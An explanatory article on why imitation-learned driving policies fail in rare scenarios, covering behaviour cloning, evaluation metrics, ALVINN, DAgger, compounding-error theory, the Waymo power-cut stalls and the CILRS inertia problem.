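# Why imitation learning fails in rare driving scenarios, and whether causal reasoning helps

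## Learning to drive from demonstrations, and what counts as a rare scenario

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of someone who does it well. For self-driving cars, the recordings come from everyday driving and include the car's surroundings and how its driver steered, braked and accelerated. A neural network learns to produce similar driving in similar surroundings. The approach appeals to engineers because human driving is plentiful and nobody has to write down the rules of the road or drivers' unwritten conventions. Its best-known weakness is that a car can drive well for hours and then fail in a situation that the recordings hardly contain. Some researchers attribute this failure mainly to the network copying what drivers do without learning which things in the scene caused them to do it.

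### Copying an expert

The *policy* is the learned rule that turns observations into driving. The *expert* is the driver whose recorded behaviour the policy copies. The expert is usually a person, but in simulation it may be a program with information that no camera could supply. The *ego vehicle* is the car that the policy drives.

*Behaviour cloning* is the simplest form of imitation learning. It handles driving much as other software handles the labelling of photographs. Each training example pairs an observation o (camera images, current speed, perhaps a route instruction) with the action a that the expert took. In early systems the action was a steering angle; today it is more often a path for the next few seconds. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to maximise the average log-probability of the expert's actions over all N examples:

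(1/N) Σ log π_θ(a | o)

Here π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy assigns to the expert's action, given the observation. If the expert braked and the policy gave braking a probability of 0.9, the example contributes log 0.9, or about −0.1. With a probability of 0.01, it would contribute about −4.6. Training therefore corrects the policy most strongly when it gives the expert's action a very low probability.

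The formula has no term for consequences or goals. Braking too late for a child and braking too late for a plastic bag incur the same loss if the policy gave the expert's action the same probability both times. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its driving model of that name, treats imitation as a proxy for serving the expert's purposes. One recorded path is weak evidence of those purposes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a path is what one human driver did under one history of interaction, and that a small deviation can make it infeasible or undesirable. Drivers also differ, and some wait behind a parked van while others pull out around it. A network that predicts a single path and minimises its distance from both kinds of recording may produce an average that no driver would choose.

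Any input that helps predict the expert's action raises the policy's score, whether or not the expert was responding to it. This makes causal confusion possible, in which a policy relies on an input that is correlated with the expert's action but doesn't cause it.

Behaviour cloning can train one part of a driving system or the whole of it. In a *modular* system, perception finds the objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning picks a path, with hand-designed interfaces between them. Engineers can inspect each part, but later parts never receive information that the interfaces leave out. In *end-to-end driving*, one trained network maps sensor data to a planned path. Many such networks still represent lanes and objects internally, and Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because their training ties those representations to the final plan. The industry has not settled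 on one design. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, began with many specialised models, such as one for detecting pedestrians and another for telling when a light turned green. Waymo has since moved away from that design, but it warns that competitors' reliance on single end-to-end systems brings its own risks.

### Scoring a policy on recordings and on the road

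In *open-loop evaluation*, the policy proposes a path from a recorded observation but doesn't drive it, and a program compares that path with the one the expert took. The usual measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the distance in metres between the two paths, averaged over the points in time. A scene often allows several reasonable paths, so many models propose more than one and are scored by *minADE*, the ADE of the proposal closest to the expert's path. *Alpamayo-R1* reports minADE over six proposals, each covering six seconds.

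Two proposed paths can have the same ADE even if only one is safe. Suppose the expert overtook a cyclist on the right-hand side of a wide, empty road and left a gap of 0.8 metres. A parallel path one metre further left passes the cyclist with a gap of 1.8 metres, while one a metre further right hits the cyclist. Both have an ADE of exactly one metre. If the model adds a proposal only 0.2 metres from the recorded path, its minADE falls to 0.2 metres, even if the car would still follow the path that hits the cyclist.

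In *closed-loop evaluation*, the policy drives in simulation or on the road, and its actions determine what it observes next. Waymo (2026) compares working from recorded data alone to "stepping into a video replay", in which traffic moves but doesn't react to the car. Some simulators respond only partly to the policy's actions. In the simulator NVIDIA used for *Alpamayo-R1*, the camera views change when the ego vehicle leaves the recorded path, but the other cars and pedestrians keep following their recorded routes. Such a test can show that a policy drifts off the road, but not whether another driver would have given way.

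Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published path errors and closed-loop scores for seven driving models. The rank correlation between the two was −0.36, which could easily be chance with seven models. It would be near −1 if models with lower path errors reliably had higher closed-loop scores. UniAD had the lowest error, 0.73 metres, but the second-worst closed-loop score, 37.72. Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 metres and the best score, 65.89.

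Other open-loop measures did better. A score that checks each proposed path for collisions, road edges and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop results across eight models. These samples are tiny and come from other people's papers, but they suggest that much of the trouble comes from measuring distance to a single recording. Path error can still be useful. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Waymo's researchers trained one family of models on about 500,000 hours of driving and found that closed-loop results improved along with open-loop ones as the models grew. Path error therefore seems safer for comparing different sizes of the same model than for comparing models of different designs.

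### How rare is rare?

Engineers use the term *long tail* for the many kinds of driving situation that are each very rare but together account for much of the risk. Examples include a mattress on the motorway, a cyclist falling, and a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

At an average of 40 km/h, 100,000 hours of recorded driving, somewhat more than the 80,000 hours behind *Alpamayo-R1*, covers 4 million kilometres. An event that happens once per million kilometres would appear about four times. The recordings would make 45 million eight-second clips, so roughly one clip in 11 million would contain the event.

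Suppose the policy gives the expert's action a probability of only 0.01 in each of those four clips. Raising all four probabilities to 1 would add about 18 to the sum of log-probabilities, which the training objective divides by 45 million. Raising the probability of every ordinary action by four parts in ten million would improve the objective just as much, even though that change would be imperceptible and the first could save lives.

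For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for long-tail scenes such as debris on the road, cyclists losing control and emergency vehicles blocking a lane. An automatic search kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,000. This is far more common than one event per million kilometres because the count includes every kind of difficult scene. Even so, the same share of 100,000 hours would be only 30 hours, divided among floods, fallen scooters, flocks of birds and every other kind of difficult scene.

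Training on more recorded driving improves a model slowly. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) estimates that a model trained on 8,192 hours would need about 4,000 more hours to reduce its error at the end of the predicted path by 1%, and about 29,000 more to reduce it by 3%. These figures describe average error over all driving, so they do not show how quickly performance on the rarest scenes would improve.

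In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a 2024 commentary in *Nature Communications*, Henry Liu and Shuo Feng argue that "long tail" is a loose description and that the shape of the distribution hardly matters. The difficulty, they say, is that dangerous events are rare and each can involve countless combinations of weather, road layout and human behaviour, so most data carry very little information about them. They call this the *curse of rarity*.

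Their argument depends on how neural networks learn. Each training step takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the parameters. This gradient is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. With random batches of 1,000 clips, the event in the arithmetic above would appear in about one batch in 11,000. Almost every step would contain no information about the event, and the rare step that included it would contain a great deal.

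Liu and Feng define the rarity of critical examples as r = −log₁₀ p, where p is their share of all examples, so a share of one in a million has a rarity of 6. They compare the ordinary gradient estimate with one that keeps only the contributions of the critical examples. Under two conditions, both estimates have the same average, but the variance of the ordinary one is at least 10^r times as large. If one clip in 11 million is critical, the variance is at least about 11 million times as large.

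The theorem gives a sound reason to expect trouble, but that factor is a poor estimate of how much, because the theorem's two conditions fit best at different stages of training. The first condition is that normal examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. In behaviour cloning, this is closest to true late in training, when the policy has mastered routine driving. The second is that the size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the example is critical. Liu and Feng defend this mainly for the beginning of training, when the parameters are still random.

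Training data can be rebalanced so that the network sees rare examples more often, but according to Liu and Feng, existing methods can handle ratios of common to rare examples only up to about 1,000 to 1. In safety-critical perception, the ratio often exceeds a million to 1. As a car becomes safer, it also produces fewer dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng mention a possible alternative based on how people learn to drive. People need under a hundred hours of training, presumably because they apply general knowledge and reasoning to situations they have never seen on the road.

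### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what happened to its robotaxis. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. Occasionally, a car requests confirmation before it proceeds. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused its service and told the cars to pull over. It has since begun sending them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross more decisively.

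Videos showed cars stuck at intersections with their hazard lights on, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, from the Ukrainian technology site GSMinfo, summarises a *Fast Company* investigation of city records, which found that robotaxis stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that day and that people had to move about 60 of them by hand.

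Waymo's cars had a rule for a single dark traffic signal, which is unusual but familiar. The company had not prepared for thousands of them at once, which overwhelmed a procedure that had coped with a few. A catalogue of rare objects and events would miss this kind of rarity, because every element was already known. Preparing for one such day also does little to prepare for the next. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the same city, and Waymo paused its Bay Area service again after one car blocked a flooded intersection and another became disabled (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*).

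The power cut is an example of a rare scenario, but it does not prove that imitation fails, because Waymo's system does not learn by imitation alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a driving model that trains in a closed-loop simulator while a separate "Critic" evaluates its performance. Waymo also lists reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) among the techniques that such simulation makes possible. According to Waymo, the bottleneck during the power cut was the confirmation procedure, not the driving policy.

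### Two ways to leave the training data

A policy can reach unfamiliar situations even in ordinary driving. Suppose it steers slightly too far to the right. The expert never drove so close to the kerb, so the recordings contain little about how to get back, and the next action is likely to be a bit worse. Researchers call this build-up *compounding errors*. Guan and colleagues describe the underlying mismatch between the situations in the data, which the expert's driving produced, and those at test time, which the policy's own driving produces. Any such difference between training and use is a *distribution shift*.

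A rare scenario can also arise when the policy has made no mistake, such as when a ladder falls off the lorry in front. To tell this apart from a scenario the policy caused, one can ask whether the expert, driving the same road at the same moment, would have faced the same scene. The expert would also have met the ladder, but would not have been scraping along the kerb. The two cases need different remedies, because recordings of cars returning to the middle of the lane don't teach a policy how to respond to a fallen ladder. One case can lead to the other within seconds, as when a clumsy swerve around the ladder leaves the car at an angle that the expert never recorded.

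### Seeing, doing and imagining

Whether causal reasoning could help with either problem depends on what "causal" means. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the modern theory, sorts questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. A junction with a pedestrian crossing illustrates the difference. When the traffic light for cars is red, a "walk" sign lights up for pedestrians. Suppose the red light and the walk sign appear together in every recording.

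*Association* concerns which things occur together. In the recordings, the expert nearly always stopped when the walk sign was lit or the traffic light was red. Behaviour cloning works at this level. A policy that relies on the walk sign would score as well on these recordings as one that relies on the traffic light.

An *intervention* forces a variable to take a particular value. If an engineer switches on the walk sign by hand and leaves the light green, the expert and the policy that relies on the light drive on, but the policy that relies on the sign brakes in moving traffic. In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) distinguish p(stop | sign lit), the probability of stopping when the sign happens to be lit, from p(stop | do(sign lit)), the probability of stopping when someone lights it. In the recordings, the junction's control box is a *confounder* because it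 sets the walk sign and also, through the light, makes the expert stop. Switching the sign by hand disconnects it from the box, so the sign no longer correlates with the expert's stopping.

A *counterfactual* concerns what would have happened on a particular past occasion if something had been different. For example, the expert stopped at a red light last Tuesday, and we want to know whether the expert would have driven on if the light had been green. Even a perfect experiment on green lights in general may not settle this, because an elderly man was still on the crossing that day and the expert would have stopped for him anyway. The answer depends on the details of that moment and on a model of how the expert responds to them. When a driving system reports that it stopped *because* the light was red, it makes a counterfactual claim, which a recording of the stop cannot confirm.

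## ALVINN and DAgger: small errors that lead off the recorded road

Around 1990, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University encountered compounding errors while training a neural network, ALVINN, to steer a van. He solved much of the problem by shifting and rotating the recorded camera images to show the van off course, then calculating the steering needed to bring it back. Two decades later, other researchers at the university worked out how badly such errors can compound and proposed a more general remedy, DAgger, in which the policy drives and the expert corrects it.

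### A van that followed the road

The network was called ALVINN, for Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes a first version with 1,217 inputs: 960 from a video image of 30 by 32 pixels, 256 from a laser range finder, and one indicating whether the road had looked lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 output units representing curves from sharp left to sharp right. The van followed the curve represented by the most active output unit.

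This first network learned from artificial images instead of copying a driver. Pomerleau thought it impractical to collect enough real images, so a program drew 1,200 images of roads by varying nearly 200 parameters. Because the program set the position of each road, it could calculate the correct steering curve, the one that would bring the van to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. One parameter was the van's distance from the centre, so the images included views from off-centre positions. On a real path through a wooded part of the campus, the network drove the van for 400 metres at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace.

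One of ALVINN's inputs indicated whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image, and the network had to output the same information for the current image. Because this rarely changes from one image to the next, copying the input would nearly always have been right. Pomerleau gave that input random values early in training so that the network had to use the image. Later driving policies had a similar problem with their own speed, called the copycat problem, in which a policy continues its recent motion instead of reacting to the scene.

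Artificial roads took about six hours to generate, and a network trained on roads that curved too gently performed poorly at sharp bends. In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained a network on a person's driving instead. The network had only the camera image as input, 5 hidden units and 30 outputs. It learned to imitate the person's steering while they drove the van at about 4 miles per hour for roughly five minutes. It could then drive on parts of the road it had never seen, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Separate networks learned to drive on a dirt track, a cycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway.

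### Why a good driver is an incomplete teacher

The human driver kept to the middle of the road, so every training image showed the road from there. When the network steered, it sometimes strayed towards the edge, where it had no example to follow. A more careful driver would have made this worse, because the images would have covered an even narrower range of positions.

One way to teach the network to recover was to have the driver swerve on purpose. In a later chapter, *Neural Network Vision for Robot Driving*, Pomerleau gave two reasons for rejecting this approach. Someone would have to switch the learning off each time the driver steered away from the centre and on again for the return, or the network would also learn to swerve off the road. The driver would also have to swerve in many different circumstances, which would take a long time and be dangerous in traffic.

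Pomerleau made the missing images in software instead. The 1991 system shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 0.25 metres, so that the van appeared to be in 14 other positions. The later system used random shifts of up to 0.6 metres and rotated the view by up to six degrees. It treated the ground as flat to calculate where each point on the road would appear from the new position.

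A shifted image also needs a new steering label, because the driver's action was right only for the van's real position. The later system assumed that the driver was heading for a point on the road a fixed distance l ahead, usually as far as the van would travel in two or three seconds. It then calculated the arc that would take the displaced van to the same point. If driving straight ahead for a distance l would miss the point by a sideways distance d, the radius of the arc is

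r = (l² + d²) / 2d

Suppose the driver is going straight at 10 metres per second and the system looks 2.5 seconds ahead, so l is 25 metres. If the image is shifted half a metre to the right, d is 0.5 metres and the radius is about 625 metres. The label is therefore a gentle left turn, even though the driver was holding the wheel straight.

Pomerleau compared three networks on 100 metres of cycle path. The first trained only on unaltered images and soon drove off the right-hand side. The second also trained on shifted and rotated images and completed the course, but its distance from the centre had a standard deviation of 62.7 centimetres. The third also trained on a varied store of 200 earlier images, and its standard deviation was 14.8 centimetres. The added images helped, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching recovery. Pomerleau attributed the first network's failure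 to learning the long right turn at the end of the training stretch too well. The altered images would have reduced this bias even if they had taught the network nothing about recovery.

The altered images also introduced a new error. Shifting the view exposed a strip of ground that the camera had not recorded, and the software at first filled it by stretching the nearest pixels sideways. This left a smear where a painted line met the edge of the original image. A larger shift produced both a longer smear and a sharper steering correction in the training label. The shift was therefore a confounder, and the network learned to steer by the length of the smear. Real images contain no such smears, so the network drove poorly. Pomerleau changed the software to extend lines in the direction of the road, and the average steering error on 100 real images fell from 3.5 output units to 2.2.

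A similar failure occurred without artificial images. On a dirt road that was hard to tell from the ground beside it, a network learned to rely on a ditch on the right. It drove well in one direction, but on the way back the ditch was on the left and the van swerved from side to side. Pomerleau concluded that ALVINN networks tended to use any feature that reliably accompanied the correct steering, and recommended more varied training. With these methods, ALVINN eventually reached 55 miles per hour and drove up to 22 miles without human intervention.

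### How one error can spoil the rest of the drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that such errors can make a policy perform worse than the expert it imitates, by an amount that can grow as fast as the square of the task's length, but no faster.

Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a penalty from 0, for no problem, to 1, for the worst outcome. Let ε be the average probability that the policy chooses a different action from the expert in situations that the expert's own driving produced. Behaviour cloning tries to reduce this error rate.

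Until the policy makes its first error, it is in exactly the same situations as the expert and pays the same costs. If ε_t is the error rate at step t of the expert's drives, the probability that the first error happens at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the policy may be somewhere the expert never went, and ε tells us nothing about how it will behave there. In the worst case, it pays the maximum cost at that step and every later one, T − t + 1 steps in all. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

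Σ ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σ ε_t = T²ε

The last step holds because the T error rates average ε, so they sum to Tε. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from how long a single error can last.

Suppose a policy makes ten decisions per second for one minute (T = 600) and gets one decision in a thousand wrong (ε = 0.001). If it never recovers from its first error, the probability that it is off the road at step t is 1 − 0.999^t. Summing this over the 600 steps gives an expected 149 steps off the road, about a quarter of the drive. If the policy corrects each error at once, the expected number is 600 × 0.001 = 0.6. Both policies choose the expert's action 99.9% of the time on the recordings, so a test on recordings would not distinguish them.

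In a two-minute drive, the policy that never recovers would spend about 502 steps off the road, more than three times as many as in one minute. The policy that recovers at once would go from 0.6 steps to 1.2. Both policies stay well below the general limit, T²ε, which is 360 steps for the one-minute drive. The T² in the limit is still right for the worst case, because in some tasks the total error does grow with T².

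The result assumes bounded costs and a clear distinction between the expert's action and a wrong one. Driving can satisfy the first assumption but fits the second poorly because steering angles are continuous. Ordinary driving errors also don't usually last until the end of the trip. The road looks almost the same after a car has drifted ten centimetres, and a policy trained on a little natural variation may well steer back.

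### DAgger lets the policy make the mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a way to collect the missing examples without knowing in advance what they would look like. The paper appeared at a conference in 2011. Its method, DAgger, is short for Dataset Aggregation and works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and a program records each situation together with the expert's action.
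2. A policy trains on these recordings by ordinary supervised learning.
3. The policy drives, and the program records the situations it gets into.
4. The expert labels each of those situations with the action the policy should have taken.
5. The program adds the new examples to all the old ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for a set number of rounds. The policy that performs best in validation is the final one.

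In early rounds, the expert can take some of the actions, since a very poor policy may spend most of its time in situations that a better one would never reach. DAgger keeps the examples from earlier rounds so that a policy trained to steer away from the kerb can still drive in the middle of the lane.

The method comes with a guarantee. If the number of rounds is large enough, at least one of the policies has an expected total cost no higher than

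expert's cost + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the average error of the best single policy on the situations collected over all N rounds. The number u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always return to normal driving within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². With u = 1, an error rate of 0.001 over 600 steps contributes 0.6, as in the example of immediate recovery. If one wrong action sends the car off a bridge, even the expert can't undo it. In the worst case, u grows in proportion to T, and the guarantee is no better than behaviour cloning's.

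The proof treats each round as a new test on situations that the current policy helped create. A *no-regret* learning method is one whose average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the policies from such a method do well on average, with each tested on the situations it creates, at least one of them must do well in its own situations.

The guarantee requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. The version of the theorem above also assumes unlimited driving in each round, and the number of rounds must grow roughly with uT. Some policy must match the expert across all the collected situations, or ε_N will stay high. Modern driving networks don't have convex losses, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover them. Assuming recovery within a few steps is reasonable for lane keeping but not for collisions.

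Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering, and the kart moved at a fixed speed. The policy computed a steering angle five times per second as a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 examples. The researchers measured the average number of falls from the track per lap.

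Recording more laps by the expert did not improve ordinary behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. An earlier method called SMILe, which gradually mixes learned policies with the expert's, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and did not fall at all after 15, far fewer rounds than the theorem would suggest for a long race. The policy was a simple linear function throughout, so the improvement came from the choice of training situations.

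The same researchers found another version of the problem in *Super Mario Bros.* The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. A policy that imitated it often got stuck against an obstacle because its training data contained no jumps from that position. Policies trained with DAgger also got stuck in early rounds, but the expert labeled those positions with the correct action, and later policies learned to jump free.

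In a game, a kart that falls into space reappears in the middle of the track. On a public road, a half-trained policy would have to drift towards real kerbs and oncoming cars to collect the situations it needs. If a safety driver takes over early, the drive ends before the policy reaches the states for which it most needs labels. Waiting longer makes the labels more useful but the test more dangerous. The expert also has to give steering commands for a car that isn't following them. ALVINN's shifted images avoided these dangers because the van never had to enter the positions they showed, and Waymo later applied a related idea, synthetic perturbations, on a much larger scale. Simulation also avoids them, since crashes there are harmless, and a program with full information can supply the labels.

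### Does a longer drive have to make things worse?

The T²ε result takes the error rate as given. But longer recordings also contain more examples, and a policy that applies the same rule at every step can learn from all of them. In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra showed that behaviour cloning can then perform as well on long tasks as on short ones, if it is trained to maximise the log-probability of the expert's actions.

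The two results are compatible. In the example above, suppose that doubling the length of each recorded drive from 600 to 1,200 steps also halves the error rate, from 0.001 to 0.0005. A policy that never recovers would then spend about 298 steps off the road instead of 149, which is still about a quarter of the drive. If the maximum cost of a drive does not depend on its length, the expected cost also stays the same. It depends on the probability that the policy departs from the expert at some point in the drive, and with enough complete recordings this probability can be small even for long drives.

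For this to work, the candidate policies must include one that behaves like the expert, and learning it must not become harder as drives get longer. Training must also be able to make the policy's choices match the expert's almost exactly. That is realistic for choosing a word or a chess move. Human drivers are harder to match because they differ from one another and respond to things the car's sensors may miss. Steering angles are also continuous, so the policy's angle will almost never exactly equal the expert's.

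*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) examines this last difficulty and gives a simple case in which a learner can reduce its average error to about 1/n after n examples but almost never produce exactly the right number. If every inexact action counts as an error, ε is 1 and the limit T²ε is useless. Rounding actions to a limited set of values makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can compound.

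They proved that in some continuous tasks, execution error grows exponentially with the number of steps. This can happen even if the expert is smooth and predictable and the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die away exponentially both with the expert in control and with no control at all. For smooth policies that have no randomness, or have the same random noise in every situation, the theorem includes a factor of 1.05 per step, up to a ceiling, which compounds to about 130 after 100 steps. The 1.05 comes from the mathematical example and was not measured on a vehicle.

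A simplified model shows why the error grows. Let x be a vehicle's distance from its intended line. At each step, the next distance is ξρx + u, where u is the steering action, ρ is a known number greater than 1, and ξ is either +1 or −1. The expert knows ξ and steers accordingly, but ξ can't be learned from the recordings because the expert never leaves the line. Close to the line, any smooth policy is roughly u = kx for some number k. Each step then multiplies the error by k + ρ if ξ is +1, or by k − ρ if ξ is −1, and at least one of these factors has absolute value greater than 1, whatever k is.

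If ρ = 1.1, a policy with k = −1.1 removes the error at once when ξ is +1, but multiplies it by −2.2 at every step when ξ is −1. An initial error of one millimetre would then grow to more than two and a half metres after ten steps. This toy system is unstable, but the full proof shows the same effect in two stable systems whose recordings look identical. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert closely destabilises at least one of them.

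In simulations of the system built for the proof, the policy performed worse as training went on, even though its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy because the system recovered from them by itself. Methods that reduced the problem included *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs several actions to be carried out before the next observation, and a diffusion policy, which generates actions from random noise in a way that can vary with the situation. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's control is stable and the expert's recordings are sufficiently spread out over the possible states. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) examines two of these remedies, chunking and more varied data.

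A car fits these assumptions only in part. Steering is continuous and many driving policies are smooth, as the theorem requires. But a car with its wheel held straight doesn't return to its lane, so it isn't stable in the theorem's sense. If it points one degree away from the lane, it will be about 0.9 metres off course after 50 metres, and that error grows steadily, not exponentially. More importantly, the theorem requires a learner that doesn't know how the system responds to its actions. Engineers know how a car responds to steering, and Simchowitz and colleagues note that known dynamics make it possible, in principle, to choose only policies that keep the system stable. The responses of other drivers are much less certain.

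The theory therefore gives no reason to expect every imitation-trained car to veer off the road exponentially fast. It does explain why lower error on recordings may not improve driving, and why ALVINN's shifted images, which spread the training data across the lane, were so useful. Chunking is harder to use on a busy street. A chunk of eight actions at ten per second would last 0.8 seconds, and in that time a car at 50 km/h would travel about 11 metres without responding to anything new.

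### A recovery lesson contains no fallen ladder

Shifted images and DAgger teach a policy to recover from its own errors, but they do little to prepare it for events it did not cause, such as the fallen ladder. Shifting a picture of an empty road in 14 ways produces 14 more pictures of an empty road. If the recordings include four encounters with a ladder, the same method gives 60 views of them, including the originals, but none of a ladder lying at another angle or a lorry braking in the next lane.

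DAgger could eventually collect new encounters, but only as often as they happen. If an event occurs once per million kilometres, the policy would have to drive about a million kilometres to meet one, and would then face it before learning what to do. DAgger's guarantee concerns average error, which such a rare event barely affects, so it could hold even for a policy that recovers perfectly from every drift within its lane but drives into the ladder.

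## CILRS on the NoCrash benchmark: cars that stop and do not start again

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) trained a policy called CILRS to imitate an expert driver. To teach it to recover from mistakes, they sometimes pushed the expert's steering off course while recording, then left these deliberate errors out of the training data and kept the expert's corrections. CILRS nearly always reached its destination on empty streets in the town where it had trained, but it usually crashed in heavy traffic. It also sometimes stopped and never set off again, even with nothing in its way.

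### A harder test in a small simulated town

CARLA is an open-source driving simulator with cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and weather. Codevilla and colleagues recorded their training data in one of its towns, which has 2.9 km of road, and used a second, smaller town for testing. The expert was a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. It drove at 35 km/h on straight roads, slowed to about 15 km/h in turns, and never changed lanes or overtook. The full dataset contains 100 hours of driving, but the standard version of CILRS trained on only 10 hours.

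At each step, CILRS receives one camera image, the car's current speed and a route command such as "turn left at the next junction", and it outputs steering, throttle and brake. Its image network was pre-trained on ImageNet to recognise objects in ordinary photographs. A separate output predicts the car's speed from the image.

An earlier CARLA benchmark counted a drive as a success if the car reached its destination, whatever it hit on the way. CILRS succeeded in about nine out of ten drives on that test, even with some traffic in a new town and new weather. Codevilla and colleagues then designed NoCrash, in which a drive ends in failure if the car has a collision above a set force or runs out of time, but not if it runs a red light. The benchmark has 25 routes, each driven in empty streets, regular traffic and dense traffic.

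| Traffic | Training town and weather, 10 hours of data | Same, 100 hours | New town and weather, 10 hours of data | Same, 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 97.3% | 96.3% | 90.7% | 55.3% |
| Regular | 83.3% | 87.3% | 56.7% | 42.7% |
| Dense | 42.7% | 41.7% | 24.7% | 12.7% |

When CILRS was trained on 10 hours of data, the share of drives it completed on empty streets fell by only about 7 percentage points in a new town and weather. Dense traffic lowered that share by more than 50 points, even in the training town. CILRS still did much better than its predecessor, CIL, which completed only 2% of drives in dense traffic in the new conditions.

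### When more data made the driving worse

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 hours made little difference in the training conditions. In the new town and weather, it reduced the success rate at every traffic density. On empty streets, CILRS hit fewer objects with the extra data, but the share of drives that ran out of time rose from 4% to 42%.

The experiment shows only that more driving data can make a policy worse, and in some cases more data helped. In the new town with familiar weather, success on empty streets rose from 66% to 72%. Among models without ImageNet pre-training, those trained on 100 hours had the highest success rates, though they did worse than pre-trained models trained on less data.

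Codevilla and colleagues blame a lack of variety in the data, which all came from the same 2.9 km of road. At an average of 20 km/h, 10 hours of driving would cover every stretch about 70 times, and 100 hours about 700 times. Most of the driving consists of a few simple behaviours, such as following a lane or waiting at a light.

These simple behaviours dominate training because it reduces the average error. Suppose they make up 99% of frames, with an average error of 0.01, and reactions to something unexpected make up the other 1%, with an average error of 0.2. The overall average is 0.0119. A change that cuts the error on simple frames by a quarter but doubles the error on reactions lowers the overall average to about 0.0114, which is an improvement by the measure used in training.

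This imbalance is the same in 10 hours of data as in 100, so it cannot be the whole explanation. The extra hours probably gave the network more opportunity to fit patterns that hold in one town and fail elsewhere. The policy reacted better to vehicles whose model and colour were more common in the data, which supports this explanation.

### Why "same as before" gets such a good score

Codevilla and colleagues called this failure to restart the *inertia problem*. They counted a failure as inertia if the car had stood still, without applying the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Such failures became more common as the training data grew.

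A small example shows how imitation can produce this behaviour. Suppose a recording lasts one minute at ten frames per second, or 600 frames. The expert waits at a red light for 30 seconds with the brake on, then accelerates when it turns green. The expert's action changes only once, so a policy that always repeats the expert's previous action is right in 599 of the 600 frames, or 99.8% of the time.

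A second policy responds to the traffic light but misreads it in 2% of frames. It makes 12 errors, so training selects the first policy, which would also score better in a test on new recordings. On the road, though, the first policy can only repeat its own previous action. It starts with the brake on, so it never moves. The second policy occasionally presses the wrong pedal for a tenth of a second, but it sets off when the light turns green.

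*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named this the copycat problem. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gave a rough condition for it: training favours copying when the share of frames in which the action changes is smaller than the error of the policy that would drive best. The example meets this condition, since the action changes in 0.17% of frames and the best policy's error is 2%. Smoother driving makes the condition easier to meet because the action changes less often, as do noisy demonstrations and complicated images, which raise the best policy's error.

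CILRS receives only one image at a time, so it cannot see what the expert did a moment ago, but its speed input provides nearly the same information. In the recordings, a car at zero speed almost always stays at zero speed in the next frame, because the red light that stopped it is still red. The light is a confounder, and relying on speed instead of the light is a case of causal confusion. If a strange shadow makes the policy brake to a halt on an empty street, its zero speed then leads it to stay stopped.

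In the new town and weather, the version trained on 100 hours ran 78% of red lights on empty streets, compared with 64% for the version trained on 10 hours. Caution at traffic lights therefore does not by itself explain why the cars stopped.

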